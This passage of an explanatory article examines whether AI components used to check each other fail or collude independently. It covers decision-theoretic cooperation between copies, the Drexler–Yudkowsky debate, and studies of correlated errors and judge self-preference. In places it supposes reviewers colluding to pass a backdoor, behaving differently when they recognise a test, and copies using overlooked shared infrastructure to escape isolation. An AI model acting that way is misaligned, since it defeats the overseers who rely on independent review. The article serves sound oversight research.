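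Programs can also cooperate without treating their choices as evidence, if they can read each other's source code. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a program called FairBot, which searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate and cooperates if it finds one. Two FairBots will cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, which holds that if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that both FairBots cooperate. If it is provable, each program will find a proof and cooperate, which makes the statement true. The system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that both programs cooperate.

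FairBot can cooperate with programs that are not copies of it, and it never cooperates with a program that defects against it, as long as the formal system it uses proves only true facts about the programs. Researchers have checked such proofs by computer. But the result applies to programs that can inspect and prove facts about each other, and a model in a sandbox usually cannot access even its own weights.

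### Copies that want the same outcome

The dilemma exists only because each copy cares about its own payoff, and it disappears if both copies want the same outcome. Suppose each copy cares about the total of the two payoffs. The total is 6 if both stay silent, 4 if one reports and 2 if both report. Silence is better whatever the twin does, so it is the right choice under both evidential and causal decision theory. Neither copy needs to predict its twin's choice or treat its own as evidence of it.

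A shared aim of this kind seems at least as worrying as evidential reasoning. If a model's aim is for its backdoor to reach users, it might not matter which instance planted it. It is uncertain whether training produces such aims or aims tied to one instance's own reward, and giving the writer and reviewer separate rewards does not guarantee aims of the second kind. Shared aims can also help the developer, because copies that both aim to make people aware of backdoors will both report them, whatever each believes about the other.

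Two isolated copies that want the same outcome still have to work out how to achieve it, though. If their plan requires them to act at the same moment or recognise a particular signal, they must each choose the same moment or signal without discussing it.

### The objections to Drexler

Drexler had anticipated the argument about copies. He described a worst case in which isolated superintelligent systems infer that others like them exist and adopt a decision theory that leads them to collude. But he argued that they would also infer that systems unlike them were checking their work, and would see that collusion was risky. Readers of his 2022 post questioned him about this.

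Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is known for arguing that advanced AI would probably be catastrophic, restated the standard objection. He thought it hubristic to expect the builders of twenty AI systems to make them betray each other if the systems were much smarter than the builders and would all do better by cooperating with one another. Each system could model how the others were likely to reason, and then cooperate if they seemed likely enough to do the same. People could not model the systems, so they could not take part in this cooperation.

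Drexler, in *All of Eric Drexler's Comments + Replies*, answered that dismissing a promising approach "calls for something like a theorem". Yudkowsky did not expect a formal proof, and agreed that some possible set of twenty superintelligences would include a defector. He thought the important question was which systems developers could produce with current training methods. He could believe that relatively weak systems would fail to cooperate, but asked how they would protect anyone from the stronger systems that followed. Drexler thought the weaker systems could help to design and test defences in advance. By this point, much of the disagreement was about how useful non-colluding systems would be.

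Yudkowsky also saw a danger in making AI systems police one another. To detect deception, they must think about how other minds deceive. He would rather build one system for a narrow engineering task and shut the project down if the system began to think about minds at all. This is a drawback of Drexler's approach, since critics and auditors need some of the knowledge that would help them collude.

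The researcher Adam Jermyn raised more practical doubts. Copies would have no reason to betray each other if their decision theory treated them as parts of one agent, and Jermyn knew of no way to build models that reliably treated a copy as a separate agent. Developers would also deploy many models over the internet, where communication is difficult to restrict. Large language models learn from much of the same text, so keeping knowledge from them would be hard. One large model might also outperform a combination of smaller, more varied ones.

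Drexler replied that none of these points refuted his existence argument. Jermyn thought collusion between copies "reasonably likely" and said that developers must still choose between approaches. Drexler noted that attempts to solve alignment often aim for a single copy that people can trust by itself, which he considered riskier than anything he had proposed. He also saw separation as a complement to work on making individual models trustworthy, so developers need not choose between the two.

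Vladimir Nesov, another participant, questioned how new the idea was, since researchers had already proposed assembling many instances of an unreliable model into a kind of bureaucracy, using different prompts to give them different roles. Drexler answered that those proposals lacked diverse systems, adversarial relationships and any concern with collusion, though he thought using prompts to create varied roles was an important idea. Nesov worried more that a capable system could behave so well under observation that observers would learn nothing about what it would do elsewhere. A group of AI systems would then need interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, to spot misalignment in its members. Drexler agreed with nearly all of this.

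After these exchanges, Drexler's case was strongest for large groups of varied systems and weakest for pairs of copies. One commenter who found his argument convincing still expected collusion in an unconstrained two-player contest, such as a debate, to become almost certain as the systems approached superintelligence.

### Independence as a property to measure

Ghanem takes a position between the two sides. Separation does not guarantee independence and a shared origin does not rule it out, so a developer should measure how a particular pair of components fails. The proposed measure is the coincident-failure ratio:

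ratio = rate at which flaws get past the pair ÷ (writer's flaw rate × reviewer's miss rate).

Testers estimate the reviewer's miss rate using flaws that did not come from the writer. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and a higher ratio means the components fail together. The ratio is 1.64 in the earlier example with easy and hard tasks, and 10 in the example where both components fail on the same tenth of tasks. It can also fall below 1 if the reviewer is unusually good at catching the writer's mistakes. Software researchers have shown in theory that deliberately using different methods can produce a ratio below 1.

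The ratio makes the disagreement one of degree rather than principle. A developer might accept two copies of one model with a ratio of 1.2 for routine work and reject two models from different companies with a ratio of 6. Ghanem adds that testers must repeat the measurement whenever either model changes.

However, a low ratio is weak evidence that two components would not collude, even though it is good evidence that they make different mistakes. A reviewer could find every ordinary flaw in a test and still decide to pass one particular backdoor in real use. It could also behave differently if it recognised the test.

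### The questions in dispute

Resolving the disagreement about errors requires measuring how often copies of a model fail on the same cases, and how much using models from different makers reduces those shared failures. Copies can give different answers because of prompts, context and random sampling, while models from different makers may have learned from much of the same public text. A developer can get independent review by using another maker's model if doing so removes most of the correlation between errors. If it removes little, the reviewer may have to be something other than a language model.

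The main uncertainty about collusion is whether separated copies can coordinate in practice. The payoffs show when they might have an incentive to, but real copies would also have to recognise the situation, expect another copy to be in it and settle on the same action. Models from different makers might also coordinate if the same options stood out to all of them.

It is also disputed whether a trait can pass from one model to another through training data that has no visible connection with it. Developers often train new models on the outputs of old ones. If a harmful tendency can pass through harmless-looking text, two components could share it even if they never interact while running and a filter has checked all the training data that passed between them.

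Finally, isolation itself may fail. Components that share servers, package stores or credentials have physical connections that their designers may have overlooked. If capable agents can find and use these connections faster than engineers close them, the components can send each other messages, and it no longer matters whether they could have coordinated without messages.

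## Whether instances of one model fail on the same cases

Isolated components can still fail together when the same cases are hard for both, as in the earlier example with easy and hard programming tasks. The more their weaknesses overlap, the more often they fail together.

### How hard cases produce joint failures

Let b(x) be the probability that a builder makes an error on case x, and t(x) the probability that a checker misses that error if it is there. If chance acts separately on the two components within each case, the rate at which errors escape both is, as Ghanem sets out,

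escape rate = average error rate × average miss rate + covariance of b and t across cases.

The covariance is positive if the checker tends to do worse on the cases where the builder does worse, and negative if the checker tends to do better on those cases. It is zero if the checker is equally good on every case.

Suppose that one case in ten is hard.

| Cases | Share of all cases | Builder errs | Checker misses an error | Error escapes both |
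|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 10% | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Easy | 90% | 1% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Average | | 4.9% | 9.5% | 2.05% |

Multiplying the two averages, which assumes independence, gives an escape rate of 0.049 × 0.095, or 0.47%. The true rate is 2.05%, so the coincident-failure ratio is about 4.4. The covariance accounts for the difference of 1.58 percentage points. Nearly all of the escapes happen on the hard cases.

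The example also shows that a checker's score on planted errors can be accurate and still be a poor guide to how many of a particular builder's errors it will catch. If testers plant errors evenly across all cases, the checker misses 9.5% of them. But it misses 42% of the errors this builder makes, because most of those are in hard cases. The second rate is 4.4 times the first, the same ratio as before.

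The idea goes back to two researchers at NASA. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, studied N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and a majority vote decides the output. They defined θ(x) as the proportion of programs, among all those that such teams might write, that fail on input x. Two programs chosen at random both fail on x with probability θ(x)², so averaging over all inputs gives

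joint failure rate = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The variance is zero only if θ is the same for every input that can arise, so separately written programs fail independently only if all inputs are equally hard. Separating the teams further would not help, because the teams in the model already have no contact.

The same reasoning applies to copies of an AI model if θ(x) is the proportion of its runs that fail on case x. If the model always succeeds or always fails on each case, θ is always 0 or 1, and two copies fail together exactly as often as a single copy fails. If its failures are mostly random slips, θ varies less from case to case and a second copy helps more. Experiments are needed to show which description is closer to the truth.

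### What happened with separately written programs

The best-known experiment on this question tested programs written by people. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

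Of the 27 programs, 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and six of those never failed. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed on the same input about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, about ten times as often, and on two inputs eight programs failed.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives the same answer in exact arithmetic but not always on a computer that rounds. Others forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared at both universities, so the teaching at one of them cannot explain the faults. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification either, because an earlier project had exposed its ambiguities.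 They concluded that redundancy might still be useful, but that engineers could not calculate its benefit by assuming that failures were independent.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Majority voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Voting was most effective against errors that only one program made. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst groups of three failed 419 times, on inputs where at least two members were wrong. The most common shared mistake was in finding the smallest circle that encloses three points.

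Each of the 48 programs came from a different combination of agent software, model and programming language. The experiment therefore shows that AI-written programs share mistakes, but it does not measure how much worse the problem is for copies of one model.

### An experiment that varied how much two agents shared

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, an August 2026 paper, proposes a way to certify reliability without assuming independence and reports a direct test of whether copies of one model fail on the same cases. The researchers gave pairs of agents 18,000 "missions", small jobs that a shop or bank might automate. The agents had to total orders, apply refund policies, check transactions against limits and watchlists, or include required disclaimers.

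Ordinary code checked whether each agent had met its requirements, so the checks did not rely on a judging model that might miss the same errors as the agents. The researchers also fixed their hypotheses, sample sizes and main analysis before seeing any results.

In the main arrangement, one agent did its part of the job and handed the result to a second. The first agent was always Mistral Small 24B, a mid-sized model from the company Mistral. The second was a copy of it, a smaller Mistral model, or a model from Google. Each pairing ran 6,000 missions. In the table, "overlap" is the number of missions on which both agents failed, divided by the number on which at least one failed. The odds ratio is the odds that the second agent fails when the first has failed, divided by the odds that it fails when the first has succeeded. It would be 1 if the two agents' failures were independent.

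| Second agent | First fails | Second fails | Both fail | Both fail, if independent | Overlap | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B (a copy) | 39.4% | 37.2% | 36.3% | 14.6% | 90.0% | 784 |
| Ministral 8B (same vendor) | 39.3% | 50.8% | 38.2% | 19.9% | 73.6% | 131 |
| Gemma 3 12B (different vendor) | 37.9% | 36.9% | 33.1% | 14.0% | 79.4% | 107 |

With two copies of one model, at least one copy failed on 2,418 missions, and both failed on 2,177 of those (90.0%). The second copy failed 92% of the time when the first failed, compared with 1.4% when the first succeeded.

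Replacing the copy with Google's model, which failed about as often, lowered the rate of joint failure only from 36.3% to 33.1%. Something other than identical weights must therefore have caused most of the joint failure in this arrangement. Some missions may have been too hard for any model of this size, or the first agent's bad work may have spoiled the second agent's input.

#### Ruling out errors passed from one agent to the next

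To separate these causes, the researchers ran two more arrangements in which the agents received the mission independently and never saw each other's output. One used two agents in parallel, and the other used three, of which two had to succeed. Any overlap in their failures cannot come from one agent passing an error to another.

In the three-agent arrangement, two of the workers were always copies of Mistral Small, whichever model the third used. The two copies still failed together on 83–85% of the missions on which either failed. This is a better estimate for isolated copies than 90.0%, which may include failures caused by one agent passing errors to another.

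The same two workers served as a check on the experiment. If something other than the choice of model had changed between runs, such as the mix of tasks or the provider's servers, their overlap would probably have changed too. It did not differ significantly in any of the 15 comparisons. This makes the obvious alternative explanations less likely, although a disturbance could still have affected only the third worker.

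Using a different model reduced the overlap more here than in the handoff, by 19 to 22 percentage points depending on the arrangement and the replacement. Identical weights therefore seem to add substantially to the joint failures that hard tasks cause anyway. These two arrangements were smaller than the main one, and the researchers had registered them only as secondary.

#### Changing the model and changing the vendor

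The researchers had predicted that the link between failures would weaken when the second agent was a different model from the same vendor, and weaken further when it came from another vendor. In all three arrangements, copies of the same model did fail together more than either kind of mixed pair, but moving to another vendor had no consistent further effect.

In the handoff, the overlap was lower for the two Mistral models (73.6%) than for the pair from different vendors (79.4%). This comparison is misleading because Ministral 8B is a weaker model. It failed alone on 757 missions, which lowered the overlap without making the two models' failures any less connected. The odds ratio avoids this problem, and on that measure the two mixed pairs did not differ significantly. The researchers disclose that they chose to emphasise the odds ratio only after seeing the data. Their registered measure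 also showed a stronger link between copies than between models from different vendors.

The result is too narrow to support a general rule about vendors because it covers only one replacement model from each. The replacements also differed from Mistral Small in ability, not just origin. A cleaner test would compare different models that fail equally often.

#### How far the 90% figure can be applied

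The coincident-failure ratio for the two copies is only about 2.5, well below the 4.4 in the builder and checker example, even though the copies failed together almost as often as they possibly could. The ratio is low because its maximum falls as the failure rate rises. The maximum is about 2.5 for components that fail 39% of the time and 100 for components that fail 1% of the time. Two unreliable components can therefore have a low ratio and still fail on nearly all the same cases.

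Overlap also depends on failure rates. In another test of the handoff, the first agent was Grok 4.5, a much stronger model, and the second was again Mistral Small. Grok failed on 33 of 1,901 missions, and the second agent failed on all 33 and on 80 others. The overlap was only 29%, but about two joint failures would be expected if the agents failed independently, so the ratio of actual to expected joint failures was about 17. Anyone relying on redundancy needs to know the rate of joint failure as well as either of these measures.

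The missions came from only six task generators, so if both agents failed one or two kinds of task nearly every time, that alone could produce a large overlap in their failures. The researchers also capped each answer at 160 tokens, or roughly 120 words, so some shared failures may have occurred because the agents ran out of room. They used a low temperature setting, which makes a model's word choices less random and so makes copies behave more alike.

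The researchers did not test copies of frontier models. A stronger model would fail on far fewer of these missions, and its remaining errors could be random slips or mistakes it makes consistently. The researchers expect the direction of the effect to carry over to other tasks but make no claim about its size. That seems right, and a developer who wants a figure for a particular system will have to measure it.

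### Models that judge their own work

The experiment measured agents doing tasks, but many safety arguments rely on one instance reviewing another's work. Copies could be more useful as reviewers than the experiment suggests, since a model may notice a mistake when asked to look for it, or less useful if a model is lenient towards work like its own.

Researchers have found evidence of such leniency, which they call self-preference. In 2024 Panickssery and colleagues found that language models could recognise text they had written and scored it more favourably than human judges did. The better a model was at recognising its own text, the stronger the bias. In 2025 Goel and colleagues found that the bias extends to other models that resemble the judge. They measured resemblance by how often two models make the same mistakes, after allowing for the agreement expected by chance. Ghanem reviews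 both results and takes them as a warning against letting a family of models certify its own output.

Self-preference could arise because a model recognises and favours its own style, or because it applies the same standards when judging as when writing. Ghanem's 2026 analysis emphasises the second mechanism.

The two explanations call for different remedies. Hiding the author's name and rewriting the text in a neutral style should reduce a bias that depends on recognition. These changes would do little if the cause is shared standards, because the judge would still consider the flaw correct. A developer could test which explanation applies by planting the same flaw in a model's own code and in someone else's, and comparing how often the model catches it.

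OpenAI's comparison of its Codex reviewer on human and AI code comes fairly close to this test, but either explanation could account for why the reviewer did better on human-written bugs. Most evidence of self-preference comes from scores for overall quality. A reviewer answering a narrower question, such as whether a given input crashes the program, has less room for favouritism, but it can still share the writer's mistaken belief about how the program behaves.

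### Whether prompts, roles or sampling make copies different enough

Copies of a model can give different answers because their instructions differ or because their outputs are sampled randomly, and a developer might hope this variety is enough to make a group reliable.

Sampling a model several times does help with mistakes it makes on a minority of runs, but not with those it makes on most runs. If a model makes a certain mistake on 20% of its runs, the chance that two runs both make it is 4%, and a majority vote among three runs is wrong 10.4% of the time. If it makes the mistake on 95% of its runs, the vote is wrong 99% of the time. Eckhardt and Lee's model implies that voting increases the error rate on any case where more than half of the versions fail.

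In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) measured how much variety makes failures more independent in programming. They had twelve models solve 224 contest problems in five programming languages, taking five samples for each combination of model, language and prompt. One prompt asked only for a solution, another asked the model to reason step by step, and a third asked for an unconventional solution. The temperature was 0.6, three times that of the experiment with missions.

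Changing the prompt made almost no difference to which tests the programs failed. Nogueira and colleagues scored each pair of programs by how many standard deviations their shared failures were above the number expected by chance. The average score was 2.04. Pairs with the same prompt scored only 0.03 higher than pairs with different prompts, while pairs from the same model scored 0.36 higher than pairs from different models. On inputs at a problem's limits, such as the largest permitted size, the average score rose to 3.39 and the gap between same-model and different-model pairs rose to 0.78.

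They also calculated how much of the benefit that independence would bring was actually delivered by majority voting.

| Programs in the vote | Three programs | Five programs |
|---|---|---|
| All from one model | 27% | 24% |
| From at least two models | 44% | 44% |
| All from one type of prompt | 41% | 42% |
| From at least two types of prompt | 44% | 44% |

Groups of programs from a single model achieved only about a quarter of the possible benefit, even though they could mix languages, prompts and samples. Going from three programs to five did not raise that share. The rows on prompts include programs from different models, so they do not isolate the effect of giving one model several prompts, but they give little reason to expect a large effect.

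Test results can also make copies' errors look more independent than they are. For one problem, 34 partly correct programs, 11 of them from a single small model, failed in 16 different patterns. Nogueira and colleagues read the code and found that most of the failures came from the same mistake. The programs relied on totals, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the values were arranged in it.

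The study is limited in that it used contest problems, tested mostly small or older models, and excluded problems that were very easy or very hard for AI. However, Nogueira and colleagues regard contest problems as a favourable setting for independent failures because their specifications are clear. Ambiguous requirements in ordinary software would give copies another chance to make the same wrong guess.

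The study also did not test different roles. All of its prompts asked for a program, and asking a copy to find faults in a finished program is a bigger change than asking it to write an unconventional one. A reviewer that can run the code also gains evidence the writer may not have had, because running it can reveal a crash that the model did not predict. The benefit then comes largely from the new evidence, so a developer can get more from a second copy by giving it different information or tools as well as a different prompt.

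## Whether models from different makers fail independently

Instead of using two copies of one model, a developer can buy the second model from another company. The two models might then fail in different places, because companies choose their own data and training methods. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* gives some reason to doubt this, since changing the vendor as well as the model made no measurable difference there. But that result rested mainly on three small models, and other researchers have compared hundreds.

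### How often different models choose the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often each pair of models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. The data came from two public leaderboards that rank models. Stanford's HELM supplied answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions, and a Hugging Face leaderboard supplied answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, most of them with ten options.

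When both models in a pair got a HELM question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question has three wrong options, so random choices among them would match a third of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice, and every pair agreed more often than random choice would predict.

This measure matters for oversight because a system that compares two models' answers raises an alarm only when they differ. At 60% agreement, it would miss three in five of the questions that both models got wrong. But the measure does not show how often both models get a question wrong. Random choice is also a low baseline, because exam writers include wrong options that tempt people who half know the subject. Two students who had never met would probably also agree on more than a third of the questions they both got wrong.

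Some answers marked wrong may be right. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models on about 12,000 questions and found 160 that every model was marked wrong on. All 37 models gave the same answer to one of these questions, and 36 gave the same answer to each of six others. The paper attributes this kind of agreement to flaws in the test.

A majority vote can still fail when the same wrong answer attracts many models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but voting gave no way to identify which one.

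### What the maker and the model's accuracy contribute

Kim and colleagues used regression to estimate how much each feature of a pair of models adds to the pair's rate of agreement on errors. Coming from the same company added 6.6 percentage points on the Hugging Face questions and 2.2 points on HELM. Sharing a base architecture, which the researchers could check only for the Hugging Face models, added 7.6 points.

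More accurate models also agreed more often. On HELM, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often, six times the effect of coming from the same company. On the Hugging Face questions, the same difference in accuracy added about 5 points, somewhat less than coming from the same company did. A developer who replaces a copy with another company's model removes one source of agreement, but may add another by choosing two very accurate models.

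Comparing accurate models is tricky, because two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions by chance. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure that allows for this:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models give the same answer if each draws its answer from the probabilities it assigns to the options. Different wrong answers therefore count as disagreement, and two models that narrowly prefer different options count as close. Chance agreement is the agreement expected if each model is right at its usual rate and spreads its errors evenly over the wrong options.

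Two models might each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly and always commit fully to one answer. By chance, they would both be right 64% of the time and share a wrong answer another 1.3% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3), so they would agree 65.3% of the time. If they actually agree 75% of the time, their similarity is (0.75 − 0.653) ÷ (1 − 0.653), or 0.28. A score of zero would mean that they agree only as often as unrelated models of the same accuracy.

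Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models, sorted them into five bands by accuracy, and compared each model with those from other developers in the same band. Similarity rose with accuracy, as Kim and colleagues had also found. Models were only slightly more similar on hard questions than on easy ones, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

Flawed questions might explain part of this trend. As models improve, such questions make up a growing share of what they still get "wrong", and good models should agree on them. The trend may also be limited to multiple-choice tests. In Nogueira and colleagues' programming experiment, stronger models failed in more distinctive ways. The least alike pair, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 0.80 on their measure of shared failures, while pairs of weaker models scored as high as 2.40. Most of the twelve models were small or old,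 but the result is a reason not to assume that models' failures always become more alike as the models improve.

### What similarity does to a judge

Goel and colleagues found evidence that judges favour models similar to themselves. Nine judges, working without an answer key, marked 39 models' free-form answers to 8,707 questions. On average, a judge's scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the models' similarity to it. Some of this correlation arises because better models tend both to resemble the judges and to deserve higher marks. After the team allowed for the models' accuracy, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained significant for every judge.

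In one case, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, which had an answer key, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

A judge can overrate related models without recognising or favouring them. Kim and colleagues point out that a judge relying on its own knowledge will mark a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer. For the same reason, their judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

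### Measurements on other tasks

One of the highest correlations between models' errors comes from forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions that the forecasting site Metaculus had settled. A model's error was its probability minus the outcome, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. The models' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77. After Spiro removed the 154 questions whose answers had probably leaked into the training data, the correlation was 0.78.

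Spiro concludes that the models act as a single oracle with noise. The correlation alone is weak evidence for this, because every forecaster's error includes the same outcome. Suppose each question is a fair coin toss and two forecasters each answer 50%, give or take independent noise with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The outcome contributes a variance of 0.25 to both errors, and the noise adds 0.04 to each. Their errors then have a correlation of 0.25 ÷ 0.29, or 0.86, even though the forecasters share no mistakes.

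The forecasts made by people on the site are better evidence. On the questions without leaks, their combined forecast had an average squared error of 0.10, while the models' errors ranged from 0.21 to 0.25, so much of what the models got wrong was predictable. People may have done better partly because they could follow the news, while the models saw only each question's title and background.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies how 1,000 pairs of sentences were related, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. Kohli converted the correlation between the models' errors into a number of independent votes:

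effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation),

where k is the number of judges. With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.39, this gives about 2.2. More judges of the same kind could never raise it above 2.6. The nine models' majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

By the same formula, groups of ten people provided four to six effective votes on this and two similar sets of questions. That comparison favours people because a majority of people also defined the right answers. Many of the sentence pairs were also ambiguous, so some of the models' "errors" may be defensible readings.

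Correlations between pairs of models can understate how often a whole group fails together. Suppose that three models are each wrong half the time, and that each pair is wrong together a quarter of the time, as independence predicts, so the correlation between every pair is zero. If the four equally likely outcomes are that all three models are wrong or that only the first, only the second or only the third is wrong, all three fail together 25% of the time. If the four outcomes are instead that no model is wrong or that exactly two are wrong, in any of the three possible pairs, all three never fail together.

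Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models tested, from 21 providers, failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%). A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that all the models would fail on only 2.3%. No method of choosing among the models' answers could get those 17 problems right. However, the count is small enough that a few faulty answer keys would change it considerably.

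### How much a different maker lowers the correlation

Kohli and Chen both compared models from the same family with models from different families. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) did the same in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. They gave 15 models true and false claims to assess, and took each model's verdict from a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. In the table, 0 means that two models' errors are uncorrelated and 1 means that they always coincide.

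| Study | Task | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Relations between sentences | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Chen | A mixture of standard tests | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen | Harder multiple-choice questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Gorbett and colleagues | True and false claims | 0.36 | 0.26 |

Changing the family lowers the correlation each time, but most of it remains. Gorbett and colleagues show how little the change can be worth. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation r, the rate at which both accept the same false claim is

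p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose that two models from the same family each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both models accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Replacing one of them with a model from another family that has the same error rate, and a correlation of 0.26, lowers this to 8.2%. If the replacement instead accepts 25% of false claims, the figure is 9.5%, almost no improvement on the original pair.

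Pairs of models jointly accepted false claims at similar rates whether or not they came from the same family. With one kind of probe, the rate was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them; with another, it was 8.4% and 8.9%. Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer would learn far more by testing particular pairs than by checking that their makers differ.

A test of whether two models fail independently on one task may not carry over to another. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between the errors of Claude and Gemini across 62 tasks, while the correlation within a group of weaker models averaged 0.90. In Kohli's experiment, versions of Claude and Gemini were the most correlated pair, at 0.60. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.43 between models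 from different laboratories on 41 hard questions, and warns that the direction of this result is stable but its size is not.

### Why separately built models resemble one another

Researchers have several explanations but don't yet know how much each contributes. The most obvious is that companies' training data overlaps, and Spiro found a hint of this effect in the forecasting questions. Across five subject areas, the models' average biases resembled the biases human forecasters had before ChatGPT's release, as expected if the models had learned them from human writing. But the correlation is weak evidence because it rests on only five data points and fell just short of statistical significance.

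A company may also train its model on the outputs of a rival's model, either deliberately or because they were in text it collected from the web. The two models are then partly related, even if their names and documentation don't show it. Kim and colleagues found that one model from Google and another from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. Both were wrong on about 22% of all the questions. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models. Similar web pages alone seem unlikely to explain agreement that close.

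Companies may also make their models more alike by teaching them to be helpful in similar ways. Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models were more similar to each other, and that this trend was steeper among models trained to follow instructions. Their preliminary analysis also suggests that replacing the usual transformer architecture with an alternative, Mamba, may not be enough to make a model's errors distinctive.

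More troubling, capable models may converge however their makers train them. They all learn to describe the same world, and some ways of representing it may work better than others. Goel and colleagues cite earlier work that found the internal representations of image and language models grew more alike as the models improved. Kim and colleagues cite a method for translating one model's numerical representation of a text into another's. Similar representations need not lead to similar mistakes, but Gorbett and colleagues found that errors read from models' internal activity were at least as correlated as the errors in their written answers.

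The remedy depends on why models from different makers fail together. If the main cause is overlapping training data, a company could train a reviewer on different text. If models learn too much from one another, buyers need to know which other models a model learned from, as well as who made it. If the cause is convergence, neither measure would do much, and the problem would grow as models improved.

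### What a mixture of models still gains

Redundancy can still be useful when failures are far from independent. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, majority voting cut the average number of failures by about two thirds, even though the agents' programs often failed together. Most of that improvement came from outvoting one bad program that accounted for more than half of all the failures. The other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures each. Voting made less difference for a typical program, as 56% of individual programs never failed, compared with 68% of the groups of three. Using different agents did not remove the overlap in failures. Among pairs of faulty programs from different agents, 55% failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 65% of pairs from the same agent.

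Still, protection against one bad program is useful when nobody knows in advance which program is bad. The results on Colombian law and sentence relations suggest that a developer who can test all the candidates thoroughly might do better by using only the best one.

Mixtures of models work best when their members are about equally good. Chen found that a varied group of models of similar quality beat repeated answers from a single model, although combinations rarely beat the best single model in the whole pool. Goel and colleagues used weak models to supervise the training of stronger ones on 15 language tasks, and the stronger models improved more when their supervisors' mistakes differed from their own. This relationship remained, but was much weaker, after they adjusted for differences in accuracy.

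### How different methods can do better than independence

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, every program comes from the same process, so a case that is hard for one tends to be hard for all. In 1989 the software-reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller considered programs that come from different processes. Let θ_A(x) be the probability that a program made by method A fails on case x, and θ_B(x) the same for method B. Then

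joint failure rate = (average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

If the methods are the same, the covariance becomes the variance of θ, which is never negative, so independent failures are the best a designer can hope for. With different methods the covariance can be negative, if each does well on cases where the other often fails.

Suppose that half of all cases involve long calculations and half involve ambiguous language. Method A fails on 18% of the calculations and 2% of the language cases, and method B's rates are reversed. Each method fails on 10% of cases overall, so if their failures were independent across all cases, both would fail 1% of the time. Suppose instead that they are independent only within each kind of case. Both methods then fail on 0.18 × 0.02, or 0.36%, of cases, and the coincident-failure ratio is 0.36% divided by 1%, or 0.36. If both methods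 had method A's failure rates, the ratio would be 1.64.

Littlewood and Miller proved that two systems can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent, but a designer still has to find two methods with opposite weaknesses. Pairing language models from different companies seems unlikely to achieve this, because nearly all the correlations researchers have measured between such models' errors are positive. Ron and colleagues similarly conclude that changing the coding agent, the model and the programming language does not produce a fundamentally different method.

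### Checks that do not rely on a language model

Ghanem's alternatives to a second model include conventional analysers and formal proofs. The table lists them with the other main ways of checking a program.

| Check | What it catches well | What it tends to miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another company's model | Slips and habits peculiar to the first model, in almost any kind of work | Misconceptions that both models hold | Fees for a second model |
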